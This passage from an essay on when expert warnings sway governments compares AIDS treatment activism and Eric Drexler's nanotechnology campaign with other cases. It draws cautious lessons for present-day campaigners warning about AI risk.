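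But protest came first, and in October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, began to meet activists, and in 1989 he backed their idea of a "parallel track" that would give experimental drugs to people who could not join a trial. Activists later became voting members of committees in the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the main federal network for testing treatments. Trials began to accept a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines.

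The activists gained access, credibility, appointments and influence, but they had help. Drug companies and opponents of regulation in the Reagan and Bush administrations also wanted faster approvals, and researchers were struggling to fill their trials. Epstein also stresses that many leading activists were educated, middle-class white men from gay communities that already had doctors, political organisations and fundraising experience. Poorer patients making the same arguments might have waited much longer for an answer.

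Success also divided the movement. The activists who had mastered the science became experts themselves, and other members sometimes found them as hard to follow as the doctors were. Some women in ACT UP complained that a small group, mostly men, was growing too close to officials while researchers neglected women with AIDS. In 1991 some members proposed a six-month halt to meetings with the government. Early in 1992 Harrington and others left to form the Treatment Action Group, which concentrated on research.

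The experts among them began to disagree about the science too. Activists had pressed the FDA to approve drugs that raised a patient's count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, without waiting for proof that patients lived longer. In 1993 Concorde, a British and French trial with more than 1,700 participants, found that taking AZT early raised CD4 counts but did not improve survival over three years. The next year the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA not to approve saquinavir, one of a new class of drugs, until a large trial had tested it. Other activists were furious, because they still thought dying people should be able to take a chance on an unproven drug.

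Learning how researchers think made the activists more credible, but it also changed what some of them wanted. Epstein does not treat this change as simply a betrayal or a gain in wisdom. A campaigner who earns a doctorate before speaking out risks the same change, although the activists had stated their demands in public before they learned the science.

People who warn about AI can copy the activists' glossary more easily than the rest of what the AIDS activists did. Researchers needed the cooperation of patients, which the activists could offer, and no AI campaigner has an equivalent. The activists also argued about trials that would report within a few years. They could therefore learn from the Concorde trial that they had trusted CD4 counts too much, whereas no trial will provide a similar check on a forecast of extinction.

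### Nanotechnology without its founder

Eric Drexler had better formal credentials than most of the AIDS activists but less influence. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced a wide public to nanotechnology, which for him meant building things molecule by molecule with tiny machines called assemblers. He thought assemblers could eventually make almost anything cheaply, including copies of themselves. He also warned that self-copying machines might spread out of control and consume the living world, a danger later called "grey goo". The same year he co-founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, to prepare for the technology.

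Drexler received a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology from MIT in 1991. His adviser was the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and many chemists did not regard the degree as proof that Drexler knew chemistry. He never held a senior university post, but in June 1992 he testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. Gore was interested in the idea and became vice-president seven months later, but no federal programme to build assemblers followed.

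In 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative and asked Congress for nearly $500 million for its first year. The initiative defined nanotechnology as work on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which covered much of what chemists, physicists and materials scientists were already doing. They now had funding under a name that Drexler had made famous, but most of them had no plans to build an assembler.

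The scientists who had just won public money also had a reason to keep their distance from Drexler. In April 2000 Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* that used Drexler's warning about self-copying machines to argue for abandoning some research. The scientists did not want the public to associate their work with the end of the world.

The most prominent critic was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared the 1996 Nobel prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon and had co-founded a company that made carbon nanotubes. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), an article for Scientific American, he gave two reasons why an assembler could not work. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom involved, but its "fingers" would be made of atoms too, and there would not be room for all the fingers. The atoms would also stick to the fingers,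 so the machine could not release them in the right place.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring molecules together in chosen positions, where they would react through ordinary chemistry. He pointed out that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins, so the general idea could not be impossible. When the two men exchanged letters in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes could do precise chemistry but said they needed water, so they could not be used to make steel or silicon chips. He also accused Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children".

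A legislator could have followed the first steps of this argument. She might have noticed that Smalley had replaced his objection about fingers with a different one, which by Goldman's reasoning is a small point in Drexler's favour. But she could not have judged whether reactions without water would work as Drexler's calculations implied, and Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said they would not. Drexler often cited the physicist Richard Feynman, who had suggested in 1959 that people might one day arrange atoms individually, but Feynman had died in 1988. No living scientist with Smalley's standing in chemistry campaigned for Drexler as Hinton later did for the claim about AI.

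Congress was writing a nanotechnology law at the same time. The House of Representatives passed a version that included a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term, was technically feasible. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 3 December 2003, instead provided for a study of "molecular self-assembly". That term usually means molecules arranging themselves without a machine to position them, as soap molecules do in water, which chemists already knew was possible. Drexler's supporters blamed lobbying by the nanotechnology industry for the change. The act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years and set up no programme to develop assemblers.

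His fears influenced the act more than his proposal did. In another clause, Congress directed the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study how to develop nanotechnology responsibly. The first topic listed was "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices", and the last was the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. Congress evidently thought the danger worth studying, though it avoided asking directly whether the machines could exist.

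The council's report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), considered Drexler's ideas despite the change of wording. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would eventually be able to do, and recommended funding experiments that might settle the question. This verdict was more cautious than Smalley's, but it came three years after the law passed.

The scientists who won against Drexler had funding to protect, an industry on their side and the best credentials. Some of their objections were also serious. Drexler had produced designs and calculations but no working assembler. The case gives some support to the view that money decides who is heard, but because his opponents had all these advantages, it cannot show which of them defeated him.

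### What four famous cases can support

The bomb and recombinant DNA each involved two separate decisions, so the table gives them two rows each.

| Case | Standing of those seeking change | Access | What officials decided | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, 1939 | Szilard had a doctorate but little money or position; Einstein had fame | Sachs reached the president | A committee and $6,000 | War in Europe; a small request |
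| Bomb, 1945 | Nobel laureates and project staff | Byrnes met Szilard; the petition never reached Truman | To use the bomb without a demonstration | Eminent scientists on the other side; a decision already made |
| DNA, federal rules | Leading biologists with senior posts | They worked with and for the NIH | Rules modelled on their own | The NIH controlled grants; the rules let work resume |
| DNA, Cambridge | Scientists on both sides; mostly lay judges | Public hearings and 75 hours of testimony | Research allowed under stricter rules | The city could close laboratories |
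| AIDS trials | Few degrees; some money and strong organisation | Protests, meetings, then committee seats | Wider entry to trials and earlier access to drugs | Trials needed patients; industry also wanted speed |
| Nanotechnology | Drexler had a doctorate but no senior post | Senate testimony | Money for other research; no assembler programme | Funded opponents; unproven technology |

In none of the cases in the table did the richer side oppose all the eminent scientists, so the cases do not properly test the money view. The AIDS activists come closest to refuting its bolder version, since they had less money than the drug companies, but both groups wanted faster approvals. Scientists with strong credentials had both the greatest success in the table, at Asilomar, and the clearest failure, in 1945. Officials were more willing to listen when a request was easy to grant or suited something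 they already wanted, whoever made it.

Even that pattern could come from the choice of cases. People remember these episodes because something dramatic happened, and they forget most of the letters that experts send to governments. Suppose 1,000 groups of experts try to change a policy and 50 succeed. If historians write about half the successes but only one in 50 failures, they will cover 25 successes and 19 failures. A reader would conclude that such campaigns work more than half the time, when the true figure is 5%.

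Selection also affects which warnings look wise. Szilard is famous partly because the bomb worked. If an equally qualified physicist had warned a president about a weapon that turned out to be impossible, both the physicist and the official who sensibly ignored him would be forgotten. Calculating a success rate would require a complete list of cases, such as every outside submission to one government department over twenty years, and the outcome of each.

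The four cases are more useful for showing what can happen than how often it happens. Toby Ord of Oxford University takes this view of the atomic bomb in a report on its lessons for later technologies. He advises readers to treat its history "not as a map" but as another traveller's account of a journey through a nearby land (Ord 2022).
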